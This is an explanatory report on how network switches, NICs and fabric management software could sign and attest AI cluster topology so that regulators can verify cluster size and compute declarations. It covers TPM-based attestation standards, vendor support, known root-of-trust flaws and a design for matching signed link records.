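# Network Switches and Fabric Managers as Witnesses of AI Cluster Topology

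## Cluster networks, attestation and why a third party would want the topology

An AI cluster is a large group of computers joined by a network fast enough for them to work on a single job. Most of the work happens on accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and training a leading AI model spreads one computation over many thousands of them. The GPUs have to exchange results after every small step, so the network matters as much as the chips. Its switches, network cards and management programs need to keep track of what they connect to deliver traffic. Together, their records give the cluster's topology, which is the list of devices and the links between them.

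Researchers who study how governments might check compliance with rules on AI development have begun to ask whether a cluster's network equipment could sign its records, so that someone who does not trust the cluster's operator could still rely on them. A switch, network card or management program would then be a witness, meaning a device or program that reports on links it takes part in, carries or manages.

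### How a cluster is wired

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a server as an enclosed unit of accelerators and their supporting chips, and a cluster as an interconnected collection of servers. In recent designs from NVIDIA, the main designer of AI chips, each server is a shallow drawer called a compute tray. The trays sit in a cabinet called a rack, which works as the larger unit.

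Two networks connect the GPUs. The scale-up network joins GPUs within a server or rack. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, sends traffic through dedicated switches housed in NVLink switch trays. The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster, usually over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers. In current racks, the scale-out network is about nine times slower per GPU than the scale-up network. A server reaches the scale-out network through a network interface card (NIC), which is cabled to a leaf switch. Leaf switches connect to one another through a second layer of switches, called spine switches.

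The example cluster here has 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks. Each rack has 18 compute trays, 72 GPUs and 9 NVLink switch trays with two switch chips in each, following *Network Fabrics*, the networking chapter of NVIDIA's June 2025 design for the GB200 rack. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip in its rack. The successor rack, the GB300, keeps this layout, and NVIDIA lists 72 single-port NICs of 800 gigabits per second for it, so each GPU has one port on the scale-out network. The example uses NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switch, which has 144 ports of the same speed, for the leaf and spine layers.

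Each leaf switch has 72 ports for GPUs and 72 for the spine, so 1,152 GPUs need 16 leaf switches. Their 1,152 links to the spine exactly fill eight 144-port spine switches.

| Part of the example cluster | Per rack | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 288 |
| GPUs | 72 | 1,152 |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 144 |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | 288 |
| Links from GPUs to NVLink switch chips | 1,296 | 20,736 |
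| Links from NICs to leaf switches | 72 | 1,152 |
| Leaf switches | shared | 16 |
| Spine switches | shared | 8 |
| Links from leaf to spine switches | shared | 1,152 |

Other builders would wire the same number of GPUs differently. NVIDIA's April 2026 *Network Fabrics* chapter for eight-GPU Rubin servers also gives 16 leaves and 8 spines.

Cisco's (2026) design for 16 GB300 racks uses 32 of its own Ethernet switches as leaves and 9 as spines, and doubles both if the customer wants two parallel networks. NVIDIA's GB200 design needs a third layer and 130 switches in all. The scale-out network therefore has between 24 and 130 possible witnesses for the same number of GPUs.

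The table leaves out some cluster networks. Cisco's design has a separate network for storage, management and outside connections. It reaches every compute tray through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. Another network connects the maintenance ports. Both are slower than the scale-out network, but a complete topology must include them.

### Attestation in five steps

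Attestation is how a device proves its identity and state to an outsider. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) gives the usual terms, which come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes internet standards. The attester produces a signed report, the verifier checks it, and the relying party, perhaps a regulator, acts on the result.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The reply has to include it, so the operator cannot replay a report from last month.
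2. The device collects its measurements. A measurement is a hash of firmware (a device's built-in software), other software or settings: a short fingerprint that comes out different if anybody changes the original.
3. The device signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that stays inside its root of trust, a small protected component. The matching public key lets anyone confirm that this private key made the signature and that nobody altered the report afterwards.
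4. The verifier follows the certificate chain. A public key alone does not reveal whose it is, so the device supplies a certificate in which its maker vouches for the key. Further certificates vouch for the maker's own signing key, up to one that the verifier already trusts.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the maker has published for its genuine firmware.

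If a leaf switch in the example cluster passes all five steps, the verifier knows that a genuine switch with approved firmware answered just now, but knows nothing about what is connected to its 144 ports. To report that, the switch would also have to sign its list of neighbours. Step five would not work the same way for this list, because the maker knows the correct firmware hash but not how a customer cabled the building. A verifier could compare the list only with the operator's own declaration or with reports from other devices.

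### What an outsider would do with it

Outsiders currently rely mostly on what operators tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all depend on self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Ansari notes that cloud companies collect, for commercial reasons, the network layout of the GPUs they rent out. Nobody collects it for clusters that companies run on their own premises.

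The simplest use of the topology is to check a declared cluster size. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for cloud providers with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. The GB300 rack reaches at most 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, by the highest figure in NVIDIA's specification, so about 70 racks would cross the compute threshold and the example cluster would reach less than a quarter of it. An operator with 70 racks could declare five separate clusters of 14, none of which would be reportable. If scale-out cables join the five, the operator has one reportable cluster. The chips and purchase records are the same in both cases, so only the topology shows which one is true.

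Operators may also want their cluster topology checked. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a company might avoid closer scrutiny of what it runs on its chips if it can prove that they sit in small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside.

A third party could also use the topology to check whether reports about training are complete. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that a regulator who doesn't know which devices a cluster included could receive accurate reports on some of them and nothing on the rest. This problem is most serious when a developer claims not to have done something. Petrie and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which a developer shows that it did not carry out some large training run by accounting for everything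 its chips did, up to their full capacity. The method works only if every chip is declared. If an operator declares 12 of the 16 racks in the example cluster, the accounts for those 864 GPUs can balance while the operator uses the other 288 for anything, including training.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to catch undeclared work by monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This avoids having to trust each accelerator, but it still assumes that the clusters have no other outside connection, which is a claim about topology.

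Export controls are another reason to want the topology. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to some countries, and buyers have diverted chips in large numbers. Petrie and colleagues point out that a data centre operator may want to show that all the devices it bought for a site are networked together there, and so have not gone elsewhere. However, a topology shows how devices are connected, not where they are. If somebody moved all 16 racks to another country and cabled them up as before, the links would look the same. A verifier would need to check location separately, for example by timing one device's reply to a server at a known place.

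### Three claims of unequal difficulty

Behind these uses lie three claims: that these devices exist, that these links exist, and that there are no others.

Ordinary attestation comes close to proving that devices exist. If 1,152 GPUs each sign a fresh nonce with a different key that the manufacturer has certified, then 1,152 genuine GPUs are switched on somewhere.

Links are harder to verify because each has two ends. A link record names the device and port at each end, and the obvious evidence for it is a matching signed report from both. If only one end signs, the verifier learns what arrived over the cable but not which device sent it, because equipment at the far end could be sending a copied identifier.

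It is hard to prove that a cluster has no other devices or links, because a device that isn't there can't sign a report saying so. The best available argument is to account for every port. In the example cluster, the 24 scale-out switches have 3,456 ports, and every one carries a declared link, so there is no free port for a 1,153rd GPU. In real clusters, idle ports are normal, because NVIDIA advises customers who buy fewer servers than a full building block to install the leaf switches and cabling for the full block anyway. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* also describes an extra port for management traffic on the company's 144-port switch, which a count of the data ports would miss.

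Worse, a port may lead to a declared device that passes traffic on. O'Gara and colleagues consider an operator who splits one training run across supposedly separate clusters. A few compromised devices could carry the averaged gradients (the adjustments that the GPUs compute at each training step) between the clusters, so the operator would not need to tamper with every chip.

An operator who wants to show that its chips are still in place needs only the two positive claims, but checking a cap on cluster size, or a promise that training reports are complete, requires the negative one.

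### Management software or individual devices

Operators already have most of this information. NVIDIA instructs operators building an InfiniBand cluster to write a spreadsheet of every connection, generate a topology file from it and check the finished cabling against the plan. Software then keeps the information current. O'Gara and colleagues name three NVIDIA products that expose a cluster's configuration: NCCL, the library through which GPUs exchange data; UFM, which manages InfiniBand networks; and DCGM, which monitors GPUs across a cluster. They think such software may be the easiest solution for a friendly operator.

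O'Gara and colleagues doubt that network management programs would hold up against an unfriendly operator, and are unsure whether anyone could mandate them and use them to enforce limits on cluster size without leaving easy ways to tamper. This doubt applies at least as strongly to reporting. The programs run on ordinary servers that the operator administers, and an operator who can edit the program or its database can edit the topology. Signing the output would not help much if the operator controls the input. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that, in practice, data centres mix topologies and suppliers, each with its own tools. In Cisco's 16-rack design, for example, the GPUs come from NVIDIA, but Cisco's own Nexus Dashboard manages the Ethernet switches.

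The alternative is to rely on individual chips, NICs and switches and the firmware inside them. An operator cannot rewrite that firmware as easily as a database, and attestation can reveal a change. However, a server's main processor has information about its own network interfaces and perhaps none about the wider cluster, and O'Gara and colleagues observe that NICs and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A leaf switch in the example cluster connects directly to 72 NICs and eight spine switches, and nothing it records directly would reveal whether the cluster has 16 leaves or 60.

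Of these two weaknesses, narrow views are easier to repair because a verifier can combine them. If all 24 scale-out switches sign lists of their neighbours, the verifier can join the lists at the shared links and rebuild the scale-out network without trusting any program that reports the whole topology. Combining views does not fix a program that its operator can falsify. This difference favours individual devices as the source of evidence, provided that their lists reach the verifier intact and every device that matters signs one. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to fit the attestation of individual devices into one architecture that covers a cluster, and how to do so when operators regularly replace failed parts.

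They suggest instead that every high-performance AI chip encrypt all the traffic it sends to other chips. Whoever handed out the decryption keys could then limit how many chips work together, however they were cabled. When they wrote, NVIDIA's H100 chip had dedicated encryption hardware for its connection to the server's processor, but they judged that NVLink would probably need its own. NVIDIA has since described its Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale platform to protect data across processors, GPUs and NVLink. That description covers only a single rack, but the claim a regulator would most like to check is how many racks work as one cluster, which concerns the scale-out links between racks.

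## How a switch proves its identity and its software

A verifier needs to know that a switch is genuine and that nobody has replaced its software before relying on what it reports about its neighbours. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how to check both. Employees of the switch makers Juniper and Cisco and of the US National Security Agency wrote it, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9683, which is guidance and not a binding standard. The procedure, Remote Integrity Verification, covers routers, switches and firewalls that contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores measurements and signs them.

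### From the factory to the signed quote

Before a switch ships, its manufacturer issues a certificate for each of the two private keys held in the switch's TPM. The identity key proves which switch is answering. Its certificate follows 802.1AR, a standard for device identity, and Fedorkow and colleagues also require it to contain the switch's serial number. The attestation key signs only reports about software.

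A switch needs separate keys to prove its identity and to sign reports about its software. The identity key has to sign any random number that a verifier sends, so malicious software on the switch could use it to sign a made-up report. The TPM uses the attestation key only to sign reports that it has put together itself. The certificates for both keys must identify the same device and be signed by the same manufacturer. Otherwise, a compromised switch could prove its own identity and then pass on a report from a healthy switch.

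When the switch starts, each piece of boot software hashes the next piece before starting it, a process called measured boot. The chain begins with a small piece of code, the root of trust for measurement, and continues through the firmware, the boot loader (the program that starts the operating system) and the kernel (the operating system's core). Each hash goes into one of the TPM's platform configuration registers.

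Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM hashes the old value together with the new measurement and stores the result:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the new measurement and ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values before hashing them. If the TPM measured firmware f, boot loader b and kernel k into one register that started at R₀, the register would end up with the value H(H(H(R₀ ‖ f) ‖ b) ‖ k). A changed boot loader would give a different final value. Software that ran later could not restore the expected value, because it would have to find a measurement that produced that exact hash. A register must not return to its starting value unless the root of trust for measurement runs again.

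A TPM has between 8 and 24 of these registers. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest what to put in the first eleven, mostly with code in even-numbered registers and the matching settings in odd-numbered ones. NVIDIA's *TPM*, a page in its InfiniBand switch manual, lists what the switches' operating system, NVOS, records.

| Register | Suggested content in RFC 9683 | What NVIDIA lists for NVOS |
|---|---|---|
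| 0 | Initial firmware and drivers | Platform firmware |
| 1 | Settings for that firmware | Nothing listed |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers for added devices, and their settings | Nothing listed |
| 4 | Code that loads the operating system | Two boot loaders and the kernel |
| 5 | Settings for that code | Nothing listed |
| 6 | The manufacturer's own measurements | Nothing listed |
| 7 | Secure boot policy | Certificates used to check the boot software |
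| 8 and 9 | Measurements by the operating system's loader | Nothing listed |
| 10 | Measurements by the running operating system | Nothing listed |

NVIDIA's list ends at the kernel. A program on the switch's main processor that collected a list of neighbours would start after the kernel, so a verifier with these three registers could confirm the kernel but would have no direct measurement of that program.

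A register holds one hash, which may combine thousands of measurements. The switch therefore keeps an event log with an entry for each measurement and a hint about what caused it. The log is unsigned, but the verifier can check it by recomputing the hash from its entries and comparing the result with the register. The two will not match if anyone has edited, removed or reordered an entry.

To get the registers, the verifier sends a nonce. The TPM combines the nonce with a hash of the chosen registers and signs the result with the attestation key. This signed report is called a quote. Because the TPM signs the quote internally, malicious software on the switch can withhold it but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

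The verifier then appraises the evidence. Fedorkow and colleagues advise it not to trust the switch if any of these checks fails:

- The signature is valid and the quote contains the right nonce.
- The log reproduces the signed register values.
- The log entries that the verifier considers important match reference values.
- The whole log is acceptable under the verifier's own policy.
- The evidence is recent enough under that policy.

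The software supplier provides the reference values in a signed file. For early boot code, one expected value per register can be enough, because the same steps run in the same order every time. An operating system starts many programs in an unpredictable order, so the final value may differ from one boot to the next. For those registers, the verifier has to replay the log and check each entry, and the log can cover thousands of files.

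Two switches can also run the procedure on each other, each acting as attester and verifier in turn. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest carrying this exchange over existing protocols that work across a single link, but they leave the details out of scope. This is the closest their document comes to tying attestation to a particular cable.

### What the procedure assumes about the owner

Fedorkow and colleagues wrote for network operators who want to check their own equipment. They mainly assume that the switch ships with its keys and certificates in place, that it has a sound root of trust for measurement, and that the software supplier publishes reference values. An outside verifier that trusts the manufacturer can reasonably make the same assumptions.

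A bigger problem is that the procedure relies on the owner to protect the device. A thief could move a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, and a verifier might then be unable to tell it from the original. When a regulator checks an AI developer, the owner is the party under suspicion, and the operator of the example cluster can open any of its 24 scale-out switches at any time. An outside verifier would need tamper-evident seals, inspections or a TPM that is hard to move, and the procedure provides none of these.

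Owners may also install their own identity and attestation keys beside the factory ones, for example to give equipment from several makers a uniform naming scheme. An outsider should accept only the factory keys, because it would have only the operator's word that a key the operator certified belonged to a genuine switch.

The document also has limits that matter for topology:

- It does not cover continuous checking of programs in memory. If an attacker alters a program after it has started, the registers stay the same.
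- It does not consider containers, which package programs separately from the rest of the system. This affects SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, which runs most of its services in containers.
- It does not cover a device's location or connectivity. Fedorkow and colleagues name both as things that other methods could attest.

They expect their procedure to make those other methods more credible. A neighbour list from a switch that has just passed all the checks is better evidence than the same list from an unknown device.

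### How a verifier asks for a quote

Switches from different makers need a common way to receive the verifier's request, and *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2024) defines one. YANG is a language for describing the data that management software exchanges with network devices. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the model as RFC 9684, a proposed standard, on the same day as its companion.

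The verifier sends a nonce and the numbers of the registers it wants. The switch returns the quote, the signature and, optionally, the register values and the time since the switch last started. The signed quote also contains readings from the TPM's clock. The verifier fetches the event log with a separate request and can ask for only the entries after a certain point.

A large switch may have several TPMs, such as one on each removable line card. Unless the verifier names a certificate, every TPM in the switch responds. Birkholz and colleagues do not specify how the verifier learns which TPM covers which component. In the example cluster, a verifier would need at least one quote from each of the 24 scale-out switches, and more if any switch had several TPMs.

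The operator controls access to this attestation evidence, so a regulator would need its permission, though the regulator would at least notice a refusal. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that switches refuse attestation requests by default and accept them only from authorised verifiers, because the logs reveal software versions and therefore known weaknesses.

An administrator can also change some attestation settings. If an administrator linked a certificate to the wrong key, a request naming that certificate might get no reply or a reply from an unexpected TPM. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require the verifier to confirm, through a third party, that the certificate belongs to a working attestation key. An outsider should keep its own list of the switches and certificates it expects, rather than take the list from the switch.

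### TPMs, makers' own chips and open designs

A TPM stores the hashes that software sends it, but it cannot check whether they are correct or stop the switch from starting. The first measurement comes from code outside the TPM, usually firmware in the switch's flash memory. If an attacker compromises that code, any later measurement may be false even though the quote has a valid signature.

Switch makers add their own hardware to protect this first step. Cisco puts a chip called the Trust Anchor module in its equipment. According to Cisco, the module in its 8000 series routers holds a permanent device identity and anchors the check that only genuine code can start. Cisco (2025) also describes a check for swapped components, in which the firmware compares hashes for the processor and the networking chip with values recorded at the factory and continues only if they match. NVIDIA's NVLink switch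 trays contain both its own root-of-trust chips and a TPM, according to its *Switch System Attestation View*.

For an outside verifier, the main difference between a TPM and a switch maker's own chip is how much the verifier can inspect. The TPM's commands and quote format are public, so anyone can write software to check a quote. A maker's own chip can protect more of the switch, but an outsider may have only the maker's account of how it works.

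Caliptra is meant to reduce that dependence. It is an open-source design for a root of trust that a company can build into its own chips, so outsiders can review the circuit design and the firmware. They would still need evidence that the factory built the published design, and would still depend on whoever signs the certificates.

### Refusing bad code and reporting what ran

Secure boot and measured boot, which makers often advertise together, give a verifier different things. With secure boot, the switch checks the maker's signature on each piece of software and does not start if a check fails. With measured boot, the switch records what it is about to run and continues starting. According to Extreme Networks' *Measured Boot*, secure boot on the company's switches aborts on an error, while measured boot lets the switch start and alerts the administrators if a remote server later finds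 a problem.

Secure boot protects an operator against attackers but does not produce a report for anyone else. It also accepts any software with a valid signature, which can include an old version with a known flaw. Attestation can reveal the old version because each version has its own hash. Measurement only helps if a verifier checks the log, because the switch will still run altered software after recording it.

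Secure boot and measured boot work best together. Measured boot records the secure boot policy in a register, which lets a verifier confirm which keys the switch used to approve its software. If the operator had added its own key to run modified code, the register value would change.

### What switch makers support

The 24 Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches have the most direct support for attestation of any switches in the example cluster. An NVOS command takes a list of registers and a nonce and produces a quote, and NVIDIA's *TPM Commands* also gives a URL format that other software can use to request one. In the June 2026 edition of NVIDIA's manual, the *Attestation* page links only to the TPM page, so attestation on these switches apparently means the TPM procedure.

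A verifier needs reference values to appraise such a quote. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* lists them for registers 0 and 7 of its NVLink switch trays, but not for register 4, which holds measurements of the boot loaders and kernel. A verifier can read the hash of the kernel that started on a tray but has no published value from NVIDIA to compare it with. It would have to compare trays with one another or obtain the expected hash in some other way.

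Arista, a large maker of Ethernet switches for data centres, supports both kinds of boot protection in its operating system, EOS. The switch's boot loader checks the signature on EOS and stops if the check fails, as Covolato describes in the company's technical notes. Many models ship with this check turned off. Arista's *Platform Specific Security Features Guide* lists 7060X5 models among them, while the newer 7060X6-64PE has the check on by default. EOS also measures its boot software into the TPM when the operator turns that feature on (Sun, 2025).

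In April 2026, Arista also announced support for enrollz and attestz, two services that enroll a switch's TPM and then check its registers. They come from OpenConfig, a group in which network operators agree on common management tools. The project, OpenConfig's *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners*, is intended for the switch's owner. The services let operators check equipment from different makers in the same way and replace the owner's certificates on a switch. An outside verifier could reuse the part that collects quotes but would need its own rules for which certificates to accept.

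Cisco documents the whole sequence for IOS XR, the operating system on its large routers, in *Trust in IOS XR*. A verifier sends a nonce and checks the router's quote against hashes that Cisco calls Known Good Values. Netconf Central's *Cisco-IOS-XR-remote-attestation-act* (2020) reproduces a YANG module that Cisco wrote for this purpose four years before RFC 9684. According to a separate Cisco paper, Cisco's Nexus 9000 data centre switches have the same kind of factory identity, a Trust Anchor module and secure boot. The IOS XR documents do not show that a Nexus leaf switch will answer an outsider's request for a quote, so a verifier would need to test that before relying on it.

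Smaller suppliers leave more to the customer. On Extreme Networks' SLX switches, an administrator has to turn on measured boot and restart the switch. In *Measured boot and Remote Attestation*, the company tells users to set up their own server with Keylime, an open-source attestation program. Nokia's SR Linux supports secure boot on certain platforms. The switch receives Nokia's keys when the operator activates the feature, according to the *SR Linux software overview*.

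The parts therefore exist, but most makers built them for owners who want to use them, so a regulator would have to require operators to turn the features on. The regulator could check compliance from the quotes, because a switch that had not measured its software could not produce the expected register values.

### When the root of trust fails

Attestation depends on the hardware and code beneath it, and both have failed. On 1 May 2019, Cisco (2019) disclosed a flaw in how the software on some Nexus 9000 switches used the TPM. It affected switches in Application Centric Infrastructure mode, in which a central controller manages the whole network. The software did not properly protect the keys that encrypt the switch's disk, so someone with physical access could read sensitive information without logging in. The flaw did not in itself allow false quotes. However, the operator that an outside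 verifier is checking always has physical access to the switch, so it could have exploited the flaw.

Later that month, Cisco disclosed a more serious flaw, found by Red Balloon Security, in the hardware behind Cisco's secure boot. The Trust Anchor relied on a reprogrammable chip whose contents an attacker with administrator rights could alter. The flaw affected a wide range of Cisco's routers, switches and firewalls. Cisco issued updates, but in most cases the fix meant reprogramming the chip in each device, which could leave the device unusable.

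This second flaw is more worrying for topology because the attacker needed only administrator rights, which an operator already has on its own switches. A verifier would have to know which switches were affected and confirm that each had received the fix, using reports from the same switches whose root of trust was in doubt.

Arista acknowledges similar limits. Before EOS loads, Arista's switches lock the flash memory that holds their firmware, which prevents changes from within EOS. In an April 2026 note, Covolato says this lock does not protect against physical reprogramming of the memory, tampering through a privileged console connection, or undiscovered flaws in the update mechanism. The first two are much easier for the switch's owner than for a remote attacker.

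### What a quote leaves out

Suppose none of these failures occurs. A leaf switch in the example cluster starts in January with approved software, and a verifier confirms this from its quote. In March the operator unplugs a declared server from one of the switch's 72 GPU-facing ports and connects an undeclared one. In April the verifier sends a new nonce and receives a valid quote with the same register values, because the switch's software has not changed. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote in April, but the register values still describe the software that started in January.

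Logging every program a switch launches would not solve this, because plugging in a cable may not launch one. A maker could also have the switch measure its settings. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that designers might give rare, important events such as configuration changes their own register. That would help with changes the operator makes through the switch's software, but it would not identify the device at the far end of a cable, which is not a setting.

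The operator also has administrator rights over the switch. Depending on the switch model, the operator can rename ports, change how the switch discovers its neighbours or turn discovery off, while still running software that passes every check. A verifier that sees only quotes would not know whether the approved software was reporting the switch's neighbours fully, or at all.

The TPM's keys alone cannot prove that a switch's list of neighbours is accurate. The attestation key cannot sign the list directly, because the TPM uses it only to sign its own reports. The identity key could sign the list, but its signature would not show whether the list had been edited beforehand.

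## What a signed topology statement would contain and how it would be checked

A topology statement would be a signed set of link records, which a TPM quote does not contain. Much of what the statement needs already exists. Switches have factory certificates, can answer a nonce with a quote, and keep tables of their neighbours to operate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a format for describing links and is drafting one for signing the data that network devices report.

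Signed topology statements appear to lack a trustworthy way to get the neighbour table from the ports into the signature, and an agreed procedure for an outsider to check the result. For now, such a statement is a design based on existing parts, and no operator can enable one yet.

### The fields

Routers use BGP-LS, the IETF format for describing links, to export the topology information they hold. Each router describes only its own end of a link, as a "half-link", and the link counts as complete only when the routers at both ends have described it. A link record in a signed topology statement can work the same way.

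BGP-LS also has identifiers that distinguish parallel links. The example cluster needs them because each leaf switch has nine links to each spine switch. Without port numbers, a verifier could not tell whether one of the nine had moved. The table shows what leaf switch 3 might report about one of these links.

| Part | Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link record | Witness's identity | Leaf 3 | Names the near end |
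| Link record | Witness's port | 75 | Separates parallel links |
| Link record | Neighbour's identity | Spine 1 | Names the far end |
| Link record | Neighbour's port | 21 | Lets the verifier find the matching record |
| Link record | Speed | 800 gigabits per second | Exposes split or slowed ports |
| Link record | State | Up | Separates live ports from idle ones |
| Link record | Time of last change | 4 March, 09:12 | Exposes recent recabling |
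| Statement | Nonce | The verifier's random number | Stops replay of an old statement |
| Statement | Epoch | Round 57 | Groups readings taken together |
| Statement | Hash of the measured software | Taken from the TPM's registers | Identifies the software that made the list |
| Statement | Signature | Made with a certified key | Ties everything above to leaf 3 |

The statement should have a record for every port, including idle ones. Leaf 3 would then always send 144 records for its data ports and one for its management port, so the verifier would notice if one were missing. If the switch listed only live links, an operator could hide a link by leaving it out.

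The signer and the verifier must also hash exactly the same bytes, or a harmless difference in layout would make the signature check fail. *Applying COSE Signatures for YANG Data Provenance* (Lopez, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) solves this for the YANG data that switches already report by putting the data into a standard form before signing. An open-source implementation exists, but the document is a working-group draft dated July 2026, not yet a standard.

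### Tying the list to the software

Lopez and colleagues warn that their method does not protect against the holder of a valid key signing incorrect data. The verifier therefore needs evidence that approved software read the ports and that nobody changed the list before the switch signed it.

The TPM can help indirectly. The program that reads the ports could hash its list together with the verifier's nonce and hand the result to the TPM in place of the nonce:

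n′ = H(n ‖ T)

Here n is the verifier's nonce and T is the list of link records. The TPM would sign n′ along with its registers, so a single signature would cover both the software and the list. The verifier would recompute n′ from the list it received and reject the statement if the result differed from the signed value.

The TPM signs whatever number it receives, so an administrator could invent a list, hash it with the nonce and ask for a quote, and the registers in that quote would still look correct. To prevent this, the switch maker would have to make one of two changes. It could let only the port-reading program request such quotes and extend the switch's measurements beyond the kernel to cover that program. Or it could put both the port reading and the signing key in the firmware of the switching chip, where an administrator has no access.

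### Matching the two ends

With signed statements in hand, the check itself is simple:

1. The verifier sends the same nonce to every witness and sets a short deadline.
2. Each witness reads its ports, fills in its link records and signs the statement.
3. The verifier checks each signature, certificate and software hash. It treats the ports of any witness that fails as unreported.
4. For each record, the verifier looks for its mirror image. A record (A, p, B, q) means that device A sees device B's port q from its own port p, and its mirror is (B, q, A, p). If the verifier holds both, and they agree on speed and state, it confirms the link.
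5. It marks any record without a mirror as one-sided.
6. It builds a graph with the devices as points and the confirmed links as lines.
7. It compares the graph with the operator's declared topology and lists missing links, extra links and unknown devices.

NVIDIA already compares reports from both ends of each link inside an eight-GPU server. The scale-out network of the example cluster has 2,304 links, so a full check needs 4,608 records. The 24 switches can supply 3,456 of them, and the 1,152 network cards have to supply the rest. If only the switches sign, the verifier can confirm the links between leaves and spines, but it will have a report from only one end of each link to a GPU.

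The value of the second record is clearest when somebody lies. The table assumes that both devices are on the operator's declared list.

| | One end lies | Both ends lie |
|---|---|---|
| The link does not exist | One-sided record | The verifier confirms a false link |
| The link exists | One-sided record | The verifier sees nothing |

Suppose leaf 3 reports a link to port 21 of spine 1, but spine 1 reports that port as idle. One of them is wrong, and the verifier cannot tell which from the records alone. It should still raise an alarm, because a mismatch is the only result a single dishonest switch can produce. Ordinary faults, such as a switch restarting, also cause mismatches, so the verifier should read both ends again before treating the mismatch as evidence of dishonesty.

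The distributed computing paper *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults* proves limits of this kind for networks that have no central verifier and whose faulty devices may behave arbitrarily, including by lying. No method can determine whether two faulty devices are linked. If the honest devices must always learn the full topology, a link is undecidable even when only one of its ends is faulty. If they may raise an alarm instead, the problem can be solved in more cases. A topology verifier should likewise be allowed to raise an alarm instead of always having to determine the full topology.

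Signatures reduce the number of copies of a report that a verifier needs. *Self-Stabilizing Byzantine Resilient Topology Discovery and Message Delivery* (2012) also uses two reports for each link, one from each end, but without signatures. With up to f faulty devices, a device accepts a report only after f + 1 copies arrive by paths that share no intermediate device, because a faulty device could alter any copy that passes through it. If the report is signed, one intact copy is enough. Factory certificates also prevent an operator from inventing a switch and reporting links to it.

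The protection depends on the two ends failing independently, but the operator of the example cluster controls all 24 switches, and they run the same software. A flaw that lets the operator falsify one statement would probably let it falsify the others.

### Proving who is at the other end of the cable

The field for the neighbour's identity is another weakness, because an undeclared device can send a copied name. To rule this out, the two devices would have to prove their identities to each other across the cable.

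The closest standards work is *Trusted Path Routing* (Birkholz, Voit and colleagues, 2025), which proposes doing this between routers for customers whose sensitive traffic should cross only recently checked devices. A verifier appraises a router's TPM quote, signs the result and sends it back to the router. When a neighbouring router later authenticates the link, it sends a nonce. The first router replies with a "stamped passport", which contains the verifier's signed result and a new quote over the neighbour's nonce.

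The neighbour checks that the verifier's signature is valid and that the same attestation key signed both quotes. It also compares the registers and restart counters with those the verifier received. If these checks pass, the neighbour adds the link to a "trusted topology", and the routing protocol sends sensitive traffic over such links. Either router can require a passport from the other, and the routers repeat the exchange whenever they re-authenticate the link.

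For a topology statement, this would replace a copied name with an identity backed by a fresh quote. It would not give an outsider the topology, because the routers use the results only to choose paths. Links that fail the check drop out of the trusted topology, although a regulator would most want to know about those links.

An undeclared device could also sit partway along a cable and pass the passports along unchanged. Birkholz and colleagues allow the trusted topology to include devices that carry traffic but cannot read it. If the two ends encrypted the link with a key agreed during the same exchange, the undeclared device could not read the traffic or add its own, but the link records would still not show the device.

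The proposal has made slow progress. Voit (2020) published the first version of *Trusted Path Routing using Remote Attestation* in February 2020. The latest revision, dated 7 July 2025, still contains a placeholder section headed "My Section". It expired in January 2026 as an individual draft, meaning that no IETF working group had adopted it. Potaroo's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, an April 2026 copy of the IETF attestation group's document list, has 13 drafts, none of them about trusted path routing or signed lists of neighbours.

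*Extending Trusted Path Routed* (Krontiris, Giannetsos and Birkholz, 2025) argues that the proposal checks routers when they join but cannot detect later changes. This seems too strong, since each re-authentication brings a new quote, which would show any changed register. The criticism does hold for changes that don't affect the registers, such as recabling.

A related IETF effort sought to prove which devices a customer's traffic had passed through. One use case was a Swiss bank whose traffic between Sion and Geneva takes the shortest path, through France, which breaks the rules the bank has to follow. At a session in March 2025, 47 participants said the problem was tractable and 52 said it was not, and they rejected the proposed working group charter by 57 to 34 (IETF, 2025). The IETF's *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)* page lists the effort as concluded in May 2025.

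According to an answer in the minutes of that session, attestation can show that traffic passed through a device, but not that it avoided all others. A topology verifier has the same problem with undeclared links, but it can at least count ports.

### Accounting for every port

The 16 leaf switches in the example cluster have 2,304 data ports between them. The declared topology uses all of them:

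2,304 = 1,152 to GPUs + 1,152 to spines

Any other live port needs an explanation. If a leaf reports 73 links to GPUs, the operator has either moved a link away from a spine or declared the wrong cluster. The 24 management ports should be checked the same way, because an operator could run a link through one of them.

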